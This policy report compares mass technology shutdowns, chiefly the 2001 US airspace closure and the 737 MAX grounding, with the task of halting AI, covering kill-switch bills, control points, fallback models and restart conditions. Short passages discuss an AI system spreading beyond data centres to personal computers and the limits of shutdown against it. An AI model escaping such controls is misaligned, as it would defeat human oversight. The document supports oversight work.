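# Fleet groundings and mass technology shutdowns as precedents for halting AI

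## What a mass shutdown is and how to compare one with another

Governments and companies have several times shut down a technology in daily use. On 11 September 2001 the United States ordered the civil aircraft in its airspace to land. By May 2012 every nuclear reactor in Japan was idle, and in March 2019 aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. This report examines how such shutdowns went and how closely they resemble what people would have to do to stop an AI system everywhere it runs.

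Here, a mass shutdown means stopping all or nearly all units of a technology, in one country or worldwide, either within a short time or by one common cause. Japan's reactors, for example, went offline one after another over more than a year, but this counts as a mass shutdown because all the stoppages followed a single accident. A unit is one working instance of the technology, such as an airliner, a reactor, a phone or a running copy of an AI model.

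A mass shutdown differs from other ways of restraining a technology because it takes away something people already depend on. A ban on future products and a pause in research both leave existing products alone, and a phase-out gives users years to find a substitute. Writers on halting AI have mostly drawn their precedents from bans and phase-outs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a class of weapons, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out substances that deplete the ozone layer. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

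They admit that neither analogy fits well. The technologies that countries gave up often had modest short-term benefits, while AI will probably be very useful, economically and militarily, well before the point at which they think progress has to stop. The infrastructure for dangerous AI work also has many harmless uses, so inspectors would struggle to tell dangerous work from harmless work. Groundings and reactor shutdowns partly address the first difficulty, because air travel and electricity have large benefits. But the people who grounded aircraft expected them to fly again, and a moratorium lasting decades is a much bigger demand.

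Barnett and Scher divide halts into an emergency response to an acute danger, a short-term pause of months to years, and a long-term moratorium. Mass shutdowns resemble the emergency response most, the pause somewhat, and the moratorium hardly at all.

### What halting AI could mean

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer produces these numbers by training the model, which takes a great many specialised chips. Computers then run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference.

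The weights of a hosted model stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, and users reach the model over the internet. The developer can halt it by refusing their requests, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it withdrew two models from everyone after a US government directive. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run. Its publisher can take down the download page but cannot shut down copies that people have already downloaded.

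"Halting AI" can therefore mean cutting users off from a hosted model, shutting down the data centres that run it, or stopping the training of new models while existing ones keep running. The phrase "kill switch" covers several of these. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require a developer to maintain separate capabilities to stop inference, terminate user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down.

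Which of these would help depends on where the danger lies. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, point out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, limits on training do little about it, and governments would have to restrict inference. They think shutting down a system confined to data centres in an emergency is technically fairly simple. It still takes some organising, because strong AI systems run across many computers and there is "no single plug to pull," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Barnett, Scher and Abecassis are unsure that any method would work on a system that has spread across personal computers. Their ideas for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics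 over a wide area.

A halt to training belongs in a different category. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would stop dangerous advances in capability and preserve access to current, safe applications. Most users would notice nothing on the day such an agreement took effect, but they would notice a mass shutdown at once, which is why fallbacks and costs are so prominent in the history of mass shutdowns.

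### Seven questions to ask of any shutdown

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, sets out a framework for comparing stops across very different machines. He argues that stopping is something institutions do, and that a switch is only a device. He asks four questions about every case: what people can technically stop, how fast and with what collateral harm; who may stop it; what evidence is enough; and whose knowledge counts when people decide on a stop or dispute one.

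These questions are mainly about the decision to halt. A mass shutdown may last for months, so three more are needed: what replaced the stopped technology in the meantime, what the halt cost, and what conditions had to be met before restart. Perez also discusses these matters, outside his four questions. None of the AI laws and standards he surveyed fully specifies when a stopped system may run again.

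His simplest example is the red button beside an escalator.

| Question | Answer for an escalator |
|---|---|
| What can people technically stop? | One machine, immediately, and usually safely |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present |
| What evidence suffices? | A hazard in plain view |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any passer-by's |
| What serves as the fallback? | The stairs, or the stopped escalator itself |
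| What does the halt cost? | A slower climb, and now and then a fall |
| What must be true before restart? | The rider is free and staff have checked the machine |

People can fail to stop a machine even when doing so is about as easy as it could be, with a marked button, permission to press it and clear evidence that they should. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught him and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the button until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within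 about two minutes. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference.

People can also press an escalator's emergency stop button for no reason, and the abrupt stop can injure riders. Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Every stop mechanism involves some trade-off between missed halts and needless ones. Barnett and Scher leave open, as a research question, what balance of false alarms to missed dangers a global off switch for AI should aim for.

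An escalator's stop button stops only that escalator, so to stop every escalator in a city, someone would have to go to the transit authority that runs them or the utility that powers them. Either would be a control point, which is a place, firm or system that many units depend on, so that stopping it stops them. The company that runs a hosted model is a control point for that model, but an open-weight model has no obvious control point once enough people have downloaded it.

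A control point helps only if someone has the legal authority to use it. Standing authority is a legal power to order a halt that exists before the emergency. Some of these powers work faster than others. Under American workplace-safety law, as Perez describes it, an inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to petition a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable. Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that crises speed up the use of existing mandates and emergency procedures but rarely create new ones. If that holds for AI, the powers available in an emergency will mostly be those already in law, whatever their original purpose.

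A shutdown's trigger is the evidence or event that people consider sufficient to order it. The AI Kill Switch Act would write one into law. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss-of-control event, or after unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A threshold based on deaths is easy to apply, but it is met only after people have died. Earlier warning signs help only if someone interprets them correctly. In 2014, staff at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers.

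While a technology is stopped, people rely on a fallback, which may be older, weaker or manual. Few technologies serve as their own fallback, as a stopped escalator does when people use it as a staircase. For AI, the blog post *Safe Fallback Regulations for Widely Deployed AI* proposes that regulators require providers to be ready to shut down a dangerous model and switch temporarily to safer, weaker ones. In its example, a threat appears in OpenAI's GPT-5, so requests go to the older GPT-4 instead and human security experts add monitoring. GPT-5 returns after people have stopped the threat, analysed it and made fixes. This works only if the older model is still available and good enough for the job, and the fault is confined to the newer one.

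The downsides of a halt include any harm caused by stopping. A running chemical plant controls its heat and pressure, and stopping it abruptly can cause the release that the operators feared. A machine can also be dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013, firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, following railway instructions. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into Lac-Mégantic, where it derailed and exploded, killing forty-seven people.

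Return conditions are what people must show or repair before operation may resume. They can range from a look at the escalator's steps to a redesign. They also determine how long the costs last, so people deciding on a halt will find it hard to estimate the total cost if no return conditions are stated.

### Which shutdowns to compare, and which ones are missing

The most useful precedents for halting AI are national or worldwide halts of things in daily use, carried out by different kinds of actors. One government closed American airspace, while many separate authorities grounded the 737 MAX. Johnson & Johnson withdrew Tylenol, a painkiller, in 1982, and Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7 phone in 2016. Both products were already in people's homes, and a developer that has published a model's weights is in roughly the same position as those companies. Unplanned computer outages also belong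 in the comparison because they show how well fallbacks work when no one has had time to prepare. Nobody decides on an outage, though, so questions about authority and evidence don't arise.

A list like this is a biased sample because people remember the halts that happened. When officials consider a halt but decide against it and nothing goes wrong, there is no event to remember. Aviation has a rare count of such decisions. Pilots are supposed to break off an unstable approach to the runway and go around, but they do so only about 3% of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. Most of the other unstable approaches end in a landing without incident. Among roughly 1,200 recorded incidents of AI harm, Perez counted 340 in which a stop was available and nobody used it. The record also misses some stops that worked, because a stop that prevents all harm is less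 likely to be reported.

The essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* suggests that people might not use a shutdown button even if it worked, and cites the events at OpenAI in November 2023 as a sign of this. The company's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days after staff and investors revolted. This is weak evidence, because it is a single episode and removing an executive is only loosely comparable to switching off a machine. Still, the people who forced the reversal had a large stake in the company carrying on as before, and a shutdown order would meet the same kind of pressure.

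Famous shutdowns are better evidence of how a halt works than of how likely one is. They are also a poor guide to what triggers a halt, because looking only at them leaves out similar evidence that didn't stop anything. Some of that missing evidence can be found in the history of the shutdowns. The first 737 MAX crash, on 29 October 2018, killed everyone on board, but the rest of the fleet kept flying for more than four months, until after the second crash.

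## The closure of United States airspace on 11 September 2001

The halt of 11 September 2001 came far faster than the grounding of the 737 MAX. Air traffic managers stopped every civilian departure in the United States 39 minutes after the first hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center. Seventeen minutes later they ordered all aircraft already in the air to land, and about 4,500 did so without an accident. The managers were improvising, and nobody had tried anything similar since a military exercise in 1962.

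*Improvising a Homeland Defense* reconstructs the morning from recordings, logs and interviews. It was written by staff of the 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry into the attacks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs air traffic control, has published its own chronology. The two accounts differ by only a few minutes on the timing of the main orders.

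### How the halt spread

In 2001 controllers at 22 regional centres handled aircraft flying between airports. A Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, managed traffic flow across the country, and FAA headquarters in Washington was in charge of the whole system.

Just before 8:25 a controller at Boston Center realised that hijackers had taken American Airlines Flight 11, which hit the north tower at 8:46. Nobody stopped departures after either event. In *9/11*, an interview Business Jet Traveler published 25 years later, Steve Brown, then the FAA's head of air traffic services, recalls that people first thought of an accident or a medical emergency. A second airliner hit the south tower at 9:03. At about the same time, Boston Center worked out that a hijacker on Flight 11 had said "planes", in the plural, in a garbled radio message. Over the next forty minutes the halt spread outward from the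 north-east.

| Time | Who acted | What had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 9:04 | Boston Center | Departures from New England and eastern New York State |
| 9:05 | New York Center | All flights into, out of or through its airspace |
| 9:06 | FAA | Takeoffs in the north-east by flights bound to or through New York's airspace |
| 9:08 | FAA | The same flights, from any airport in the country |
| 9:25 | Command Center | All civilian takeoffs, whatever the destination |
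| 9:42 to 9:45 | Command Center | All civilian flying, with aircraft to land at the nearest airport |
| 10:39 | FAA | Takeoffs and landings at all airports, by formal notice |

By 9:25 managers knew that two airliners had crashed and that a third, American 77, was missing. Someone at the Command Center asked headquarters whether to order a nationwide ground stop. The Command Center ordered one while executives were still discussing the question.

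A ground stop keeps aircraft from taking off but does not affect those already flying. Hijackers seized a fourth airliner, United 93, at about 9:28, three minutes after the national stop began. At 9:42 the Command Center learned from television that a plane had hit the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as its national operations manager, then ordered every FAA facility to tell all airborne aircraft to land. The FAA gives the time of this order as 9:45.

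The hijackers of United 93 ignored the landing order and flew on towards Washington until the plane crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, after the passengers fought back. None of the other aircraft in the air had hijackers aboard, so the order probably didn't prevent an attack. But nobody could know that at the time, and each landing left one fewer aircraft to suspect. *Looking Back on 9/11*, by the FAA's historian Theresa Kraus, describes a stream of false reports reaching headquarters, including reports of a bomb at the State Department and further hijackings.

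Accounts of when the airspace was cleared differ by more than two hours. The FAA says that commercial and private flights had cleared the 48 contiguous states by 12:15 p.m. Dwyre, an archivist at the National Archives, gives 12:16 in *Shutting Down the Sky*. Aviation International News reported in *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) that the last airliner caught aloft by the order landed at 2:07 p.m. Brown remembers finishing at around 11:30 a.m. Clearing the airspace therefore took somewhere between two and four and a half hours, and some of the difference may come from counting different kinds of flight.

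### Who gave the order

The Department of Transportation at first said that its secretary, Norman Mineta, had ordered all airborne traffic grounded at 9:25. AIN pointed out in a follow-up article that regional stops were well under way by then. It reported that Jane Garvey, the FAA administrator, issued a verbal national ground stop at 9:26, following New York Center's lead and a verbal order from Mineta, and signed a written version three minutes later. Brown gives a different account, in which he, Garvey and her deputy were in a secure room, on a video link with Mineta and Vice President Cheney, when his team got the task of bringing all aircraft down.

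Distinguishing the two national orders resolves some of this conflict. Mineta's time of 9:25 matches the ground stop. The order to land came after the Pentagon crash, and early official statements seem to have confused the two. Senior officials may well also have given orders that people in Herndon had already carried out.

According to the Commission staff, the Command Center acted on its own and Sliney ordered the landing. This account has the best support because the staff could check it against recordings of the FAA's phone lines. If they are right, Sliney, a mid-level manager, made the decision and his superiors endorsed it afterwards.

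Requests for military help went much worse that morning. Under the protocol for hijackings, FAA headquarters had to ask the Pentagon for fighters, and the Pentagon had to get approval from the defence secretary's office. At 9:36 Cleveland Center asked whether anyone had requested fighters for United 93. The Command Center answered that people well above them had to decide. Thirteen minutes later the Command Center raised the matter with headquarters and was told that "everybody just left the room." Nobody at headquarters ever made the request. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since fighters might have shot down an airliner, and an order to land carries no such risk. Still, the managers in Herndon acted quickly only when they thought the decision was theirs.

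Their confidence may have come partly from an August 1999 reform, in which the FAA agreed to give the Command Center more authority over large parts of the network to reduce delays.

The number of aircraft is uncertain too. Early estimates put it at 4,300. Garvey told Congress on 21 September that 4,873 aircraft had been flying under instrument rules, which left out those flying by sight. The FAA later settled on 4,546 at the time of the national order. Flight International quoted Mineta as saying that 2,100 civil transports were on the ground within two hours, which appears to count only larger aircraft. "About 4,500" is a reasonable summary, though it leaves out an unknown number of small planes.

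### Why nearly everyone landed

The order was extraordinary, but it went out over channels that controllers and airlines were already using that morning for ordinary traffic. An aircraft under instrument flight rules follows a filed plan and stays in radio contact with a controller. The Command Center could reach every regional centre, and each controller had a manageable number of pilots to talk to. The controller who lost contact with American 77, for instance, had fourteen other planes in his sector. Airlines repeated the order to their crews through company networks and a text link to the cockpit.

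The closure also required pilots to land, which they were going to do anyway, only sooner. Most airliners continued to the first suitable airport, which in most cases was their destination. Southwest, which flies many short routes, had only three aircraft land somewhere unplanned. Continental was stricter with its crews and ordered 100 diversions. Gates at the big airports filled within minutes, and later arrivals had to queue on the taxiways.

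Like the chemical plants described earlier, an airliner in flight is dangerous to stop abruptly. It has to land first, so the FAA could halt flying only because it kept air traffic control running. Controllers, runways and radio beacons all had to keep working until the last plane was down.

The Command Center had much less control over small aircraft flying under visual rules, whose pilots navigate by sight and often need no controller. The country had about 460 airports with control towers and more than 15,000 without, and officials admitted that afternoon that it would be hard to prevent takeoffs from those without. On 12 September two F-16s escorted a Cessna to the ground near Martinsburg, West Virginia, and AIN heard unconfirmed reports of at least a dozen similar cases. Once limited flying resumed, some private operators gave false callsigns to get around the restrictions. Much like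 people who run a downloaded AI model on their own hardware, these pilots could operate without a central point of control, so the government had to find them one at a time.

### The plan nobody remembered

The government had already planned a shutdown of the system and carried out several, contrary to Brown's claim that no protocol existed for one and that the government had never contemplated needing one.

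The plan was called Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids, or SCATANA, and dated from June 1971. It replaced earlier Cold War plans and set out what the military, the FAA and the Federal Communications Commission would do in a defence emergency. Once the military confirmed an emergency, controllers would divert and land all non-military aircraft, and a priority list would decide who could fly afterwards, starting with the president. In November 1979 officials began to put SCATANA into effect after a false alarm at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, but stopped before a full grounding.

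Accounts differ on how far officials used the plan in 2001. AIN reported that they launched the plan's key procedures without invoking it by name. It added that the FAA's leaders probably didn't know the plan existed, and that the agency later pulled a copy from its archives to review. General Ralph Eberhart, then commander of NORAD, told the Commission in 2004 that the military had applied a modified version. Navigation beacons stayed on, the FAA kept control of traffic, and police and medical flights could continue.

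The modifications were important because SCATANA was designed for an attack by Soviet bombers, so it covered control of the navigation beacons as well as the aircraft. Switching off the beacons while thousands of airliners were trying to land could have caused crashes. Forgetting the plan therefore seems to have done little harm, though a rehearsed procedure might have saved some of the minutes between 9:03 and 9:42.

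The earlier shutdowns were exercises named Sky Shield. NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which operated America's nuclear bombers, wanted to test air defences against mock raids without airliners in the way. Once a year from 1960 to 1962, they cleared civil aircraft from the skies over Canada and the United States, except Hawaii.

The largest, Sky Shield II, lasted twelve hours from the afternoon of 14 October 1961. Airlines cancelled 2,900 flights, affecting 125,000 passengers. The airlines had more than two months' notice, and at least 50 airports put airliners on public display. At Idlewild in New York, now Kennedy airport, 40,000 people came. The grounding order was a published regulation, with exemptions for emergencies such as fires, floods and urgent medical treatment.

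Garvey told Congress that 2001 was the first time the country had grounded all its civil aircraft. The FAA later acknowledged the earlier Sky Shield exercises, which had also grounded civil aircraft, and now calls the 2001 shutdown the first unplanned one. The Sky Shield groundings show that a total halt can cost little when everyone knows in advance when it will begin and end, which airlines did not know in 2001.

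### Canada takes the overflow

About 500 flights were on their way to the United States when the attacks began. Those less than halfway across the ocean could turn back, and several European airlines recalled theirs. Canada's transport minister, David Collenette, closed Canadian airports to most departures and opened them to the remaining flights, in what became known as Operation Yellow Ribbon. One or two aircraft entered Canadian airspace every minute.

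Transport Canada counted 224 flights diverted to Canada, with more than 33,000 passengers, while Nav Canada, which runs the country's air traffic control, counted 239. For security, officials tried to steer flights from Europe away from Toronto, Ottawa and Montreal, which sent much of the traffic to smaller cities on the Atlantic coast. Gander, a Newfoundland town of fewer than 10,000 people, received 38 airliners carrying about 6,600 passengers and crew.

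Brown says this went smoothly because the two countries cooperated closely and had made their air traffic systems largely compatible. The United States was in effect asking Canada to take in aircraft that it considered too dangerous to admit. The aircraft turned out not to be dangerous, but the precautions carried their own risk. Canadian fighters escorted a Korean Air flight to Whitehorse after a faulty transponder and a translation error made it look hijacked. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien revealed a year later that he had authorised shooting it down if the fighter pilots believed terrorists were aboard.

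### Reopening in stages

Brown says closing the system was the easy part. He proposed restarting it as early as the next morning, then spent days arguing the case before the National Security Council, the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department. His first requests included organ transplant flights and flights in rural Alaska that take women in late pregnancy to regional clinics. He argued that such flights posed little threat and that their benefits far exceeded the risk.

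Officials had no conditions ready for reopening the airspace, so they wrote them as they went along. They allowed flights to resume one class of aircraft at a time, starting with those that controllers could track most closely.

| Date | Who could fly again | On what condition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Diverted airliners finishing their journeys, and empty aircraft moving into position | Only the original passengers could reboard, and airports had to have new security measures in place |
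| 13 September | American commercial airlines and cargo carriers | The airport had to pass an 11-point security certification |
| 14 September | Private aircraft flying under instrument rules | They had to stay 25 nautical miles from New York and Washington |
| 19 September | Most private aircraft flying by sight | They had to stay out of the airspace around 30 major airports |
| 4 October | Airliners at Reagan National, the airport closest to central Washington | Six airlines could serve eight airports, with strict screening and hand luggage limits |

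The security measures included searching every aircraft and airport, ending kerbside check-in and keeping people without tickets out of the departure areas. On 13 September the FAA's list of certified airports grew from 52 to at least 200 within three hours. By 4:30 that afternoon, 250 commercial aircraft were in the air. The country normally had about 40,000 flights a day.

Officials also reversed some of the reopening. According to a day-by-day log in AIN, Mineta cleared private aircraft to fly on 13 September but withdrew permission the same day, after the FBI and CIA objected. Crop-dusters returned on 14 September and were grounded again two days later because officials feared that terrorists might use them to spread chemicals. They resumed flying on 18 September, away from the busiest airports, until the FAA banned them again on 23 September. Foreign airlines had to show that they met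 the new security standards. Aeroflot and Turkish Airlines were among the first to return because officials judged that carriers used to security threats already had better screening.

None of these conditions required proof that the danger had passed, which nobody could have supplied. Brown recalls feeling relieved once the last aircraft was down, but also thinking that there might be attackers "who had not been activated." Officials could check whether an airport had searched its planes and posted its guards, so they made the return to flying depend on that. Flights resumed within days, although nobody yet knew whether the danger had passed.

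### What the closure cost

People who needed to travel had tolerable alternatives on land. Amtrak suspended its trains in the north-east, resumed them by six that evening with nearly twice the usual load, and added 30% more capacity the next day. Greyhound's buses ran at close to normal levels on 12 September. Many passengers rented cars to drive home, until none were left. Freight had fewer alternatives. FedEx and UPS aircraft were grounded, and Brown warned colleagues that factories would soon have to close and lay people off if cargo didn't move.

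The airlines' losses from the closure are harder to separate out, because months of low passenger numbers followed the two days without flights. Continental blamed the closure when it announced on 15 September that it would cut its schedule by a fifth and lay off as many as 12,000 workers. US Airways followed with 11,000 layoffs. Midway Airlines closed permanently within twelve hours of the attacks, but it was already in bankruptcy. A week later, only 60% of commercial flights had resumed. Some smaller losses came more directly from the restrictions. For example, the ban on visual flying forced the cancellation of the Reno Air Races, which cost the city about $40 million in related revenue.

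Members of Congress introduced a $15 billion rescue bill two days after the attacks. The law that passed later in September offered airlines up to $5 billion in compensation, plus loan guarantees. The compensation covered direct losses from the federal ground stop and further losses caused by the attacks through the end of the year, so it isn't a measure of what the closure alone cost. The law set a precedent for the government paying firms whose business it had halted, and companies facing a similar order would no doubt cite it.

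The most alarming estimates of harm concern road deaths. Driving is more dangerous per mile than flying, and after the attacks many Americans drove instead. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) controlled for weather, road conditions and existing trends, and estimated that this switch caused 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001. The effect faded with time, but they think the total may have reached 2,300. A figure of about 1,600 deaths over the following year also circulates, for instance in Bosveld's magazine item *How Terrorism Paranoia Killed 1,600 Americans in 2002*, which draws on the writer Daniel Gardner.

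The estimated deaths reflect people avoiding flights out of fear, not the shutdown itself. Commercial flights resumed on 13 September, and the estimates cover months when anyone who wanted to fly could do so. In the first 20 days after the attacks, which include the closure, the national rate of road deaths was not appreciably different from the year before, although less severe injuries rose. The studies still suggest that a fallback can be more dangerous than the technology it replaces, and a longer closure would have pushed many more people onto the roads.

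### El Paso, 2026

The FAA has stopped departures nationwide only twice since 2001, in January 2023 and November 2026, both times because of computer failures, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). Its action over a single city in February 2026 was more like the 2001 closure.

Late on 10 February the agency closed the airspace above El Paso, Texas, and said that it would stay closed for ten days, but it reopened after about seven and a half hours. Reuters' *El Paso flights resume after sudden closure due to drone security concerns* (2026) reported that the closure surprised the mayor, the airlines, the acting head of airport security and the White House. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, New Mexico, about 45 miles away. According to News From The States, the mayor said that surgical equipment had also failed to reach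 the city's hospitals. At the airport, only 14 flights were cancelled and 13 delayed.

Officials publicly disagreed about why the airspace around El Paso had been closed. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, blamed a drone from a Mexican drug cartel. Rose (2026), in *The airspace around El Paso is open again*, reported that local leaders replied that such drones are common along the border. Anonymous officials told Reuters that the FAA was worried about an anti-drone laser that the Army was testing beside the airport. Ding (2026), in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*, reported that the Pentagon had let the border agency use the laser without notifying the FAA.

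The order was as easy to carry out as the one in 2001, but its trigger was a dispute inside the government that outsiders couldn't see, so the people affected couldn't judge whether the halt made sense or how long to prepare for. Hospitals suffered most. An exemption for medical flights, like the one officials arranged on the first day in 2001, would have spared them some of the trouble.

The closure may nevertheless have achieved its purpose. The FAA lifted it after the Army agreed to further safety tests, and shortly after officials discussed the matter in the White House chief of staff's office. If the anonymous accounts are right, the FAA used its power over civil aircraft to pressure an agency it could not command. The pressure didn't last long. On 26 February the military used the laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to the border agency, and the FAA closed the airspace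 around Fort Hancock, 50 miles away. Joint tests began in New Mexico in March.

Duffy denied that closing El Paso's airspace had been a mistake, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOT’s Duffy Will Brief Congress Next Week on El Paso Shutdown* (2026). In June, New Mexico congressman Gabe Vasquez was still pressing for an official report on what had caused the closure (Lopez, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*, 2026).

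## The worldwide grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 to 2021

When 59 operators were flying the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, nobody had the power to ground it worldwide. On 11 September 2001, by contrast, one agency could close US airspace because it controlled the country's air traffic. The 737 MAX fleet still stopped flying within about three days of its second fatal crash, as national regulators banned the aircraft one after another. The FAA, which had certified the design, was the last major regulator to act. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the second came three months after the FAA's own staff had projected further crashes.

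### How the fault worked

The MAX is a version of Boeing's 737 with new engines in a different position, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. If the nose rises too far, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing lift. Boeing countered this tendency with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically lowered the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, as *Software is infrastructure* (2025) explains in its study of costly software failures.

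One bad sensor could therefore set off the following sequence:

1. Soon after take-off the pilots retract the wing flaps. MCAS works only when the flaps are up.
2. The sensor gives a reading far above the true angle, so MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and the nose drops.
3. The pilots pull back on the controls and use a thumb switch to tilt the stabiliser back.
4. The reading is still wrong, so a few seconds later MCAS pushes the nose down again.
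5. The cycle repeats until the pilots cut power to the stabiliser's motor or lose control.

The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 fought more than 20 automatic nose-down commands after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Their aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Both aircraft had faulty angle-of-attack data.

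Boeing relied mainly on the crew to protect against a bad sensor by recognising the problem and switching off the motor. But most crews had never heard of MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing had asked the FAA in 2016 to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed. A cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft with an optional display, fewer than a fifth of the total. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, put off the repair until 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS command in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in FAA guidance, and had judged the result catastrophic.

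### Why the Lion Air crash did not ground the fleet

The FAA knew within about a week of the Lion Air crash that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS, but it decided that pilots could manage the risk in the meantime. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators of a type of aircraft. The directive required crews to treat an unexplained nose-down movement as a "runaway stabiliser", a failure they already trained for.

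FAA staff had removed the only mention of MCAS from the draft directive. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the agency, explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force, told Congress that the directive was clearly insufficient. She argued that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and that pilots without training on the system would be slow to diagnose the failure.

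On 3 December FAA staff estimated the risk of further crashes if the directive stayed in force but nobody fixed the software. Even assuming that 99 in 100 crews would respond correctly to a false MCAS command, they projected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths for an assumed fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. The MAX stayed in service after a review board in the FAA's Seattle office considered the analysis on 11 December.

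The projection of 15 crashes covered 4,800 aircraft, more than ten times as many as were then flying, over 30 years. That is about one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. The FAA expected Boeing's fix by July 2019, and the same rate implies roughly a 2% chance of another crash among the few hundred aircraft flying until then. An official could conclude from that figure that a temporary warning to pilots was enough, although 2% is a high risk when a crash would kill everyone on board.

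However, the figure depended heavily on the assumption about crews. If one crew in ten failed to respond in time, the chance of a crash before July would have been nearer 20%. The 2012 simulator test had given Boeing reason to doubt the assumption, but the House committee found no evidence that the company had shared the result with the FAA. Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the unrepaired software between the two crashes.

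It is unclear how far up the agency the assessment went. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told investigators that he did not know its details. He defended the decision to let the plane keep flying, saying that pilots are part of the system and the agency relies on them to do certain things. In February 2019 he and colleagues described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off". An FAA office had just drafted a review of how Boeing certified MCAS and found no breach of the rules.

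The public learned of the projection only in December 2019, when the committee released it, FlightGlobal reported. At a hearing that day, Dickson said the agency had believed the November directive was sufficient, according to Aerospace America. A panel of the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's method. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the agency declined to discuss the 2018 assessment with the panel. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the House report and judged everyone with hindsight, but the report's account of these months rests largely on documents from Boeing and the FAA.

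### Three days in March

The Ethiopian crash happened on a Sunday morning. Regulators had almost no flight data, but they knew that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed shortly after take-off within five months.

| Date in March 2019 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 11th | China | Grounded the MAX 8 at all Chinese airlines |
| 11th | FAA | Told other regulators that it had no data on which to act |
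| 12th | Singapore, Australia, Britain and others | Banned the MAX |
| 12th, 19:00 UTC | European Union | Suspended all MAX flights |
| 12th, 6:10 p.m. in Washington | FAA | Repeated that it had no basis for a grounding |
| 13th | Canada | Banned the MAX, citing satellite data |
| 13th, 3:00 p.m. in Washington | FAA | Grounded the MAX |

China acted within 20 hours, according to Zhou and Lu in *China’s ‘zero tolerance’ attitude means grounding troubled Boeing 737 Max 8*. DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019) reports that the regulator acted because both aircraft were newly delivered and had crashed during take-off.

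The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reasoned similarly. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2019) states that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events." Thailand's regulator, the CAAT (2019), extended its suspension to the larger MAX 9 because nobody had established the cause of the crashes or shown that safeguards were in place.

The FAA wanted evidence of a common cause before it acted. Its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) acknowledged that people were drawing comparisons with the Lion Air crash but said the agency had received no data from which to draw conclusions. The notice also told foreign regulators that Boeing was redesigning MCAS and that the FAA expected to require the changes by April. This did little to reassure regulators who were wondering whether the software was dangerous,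 and EASA cited the notice among its reasons for acting.

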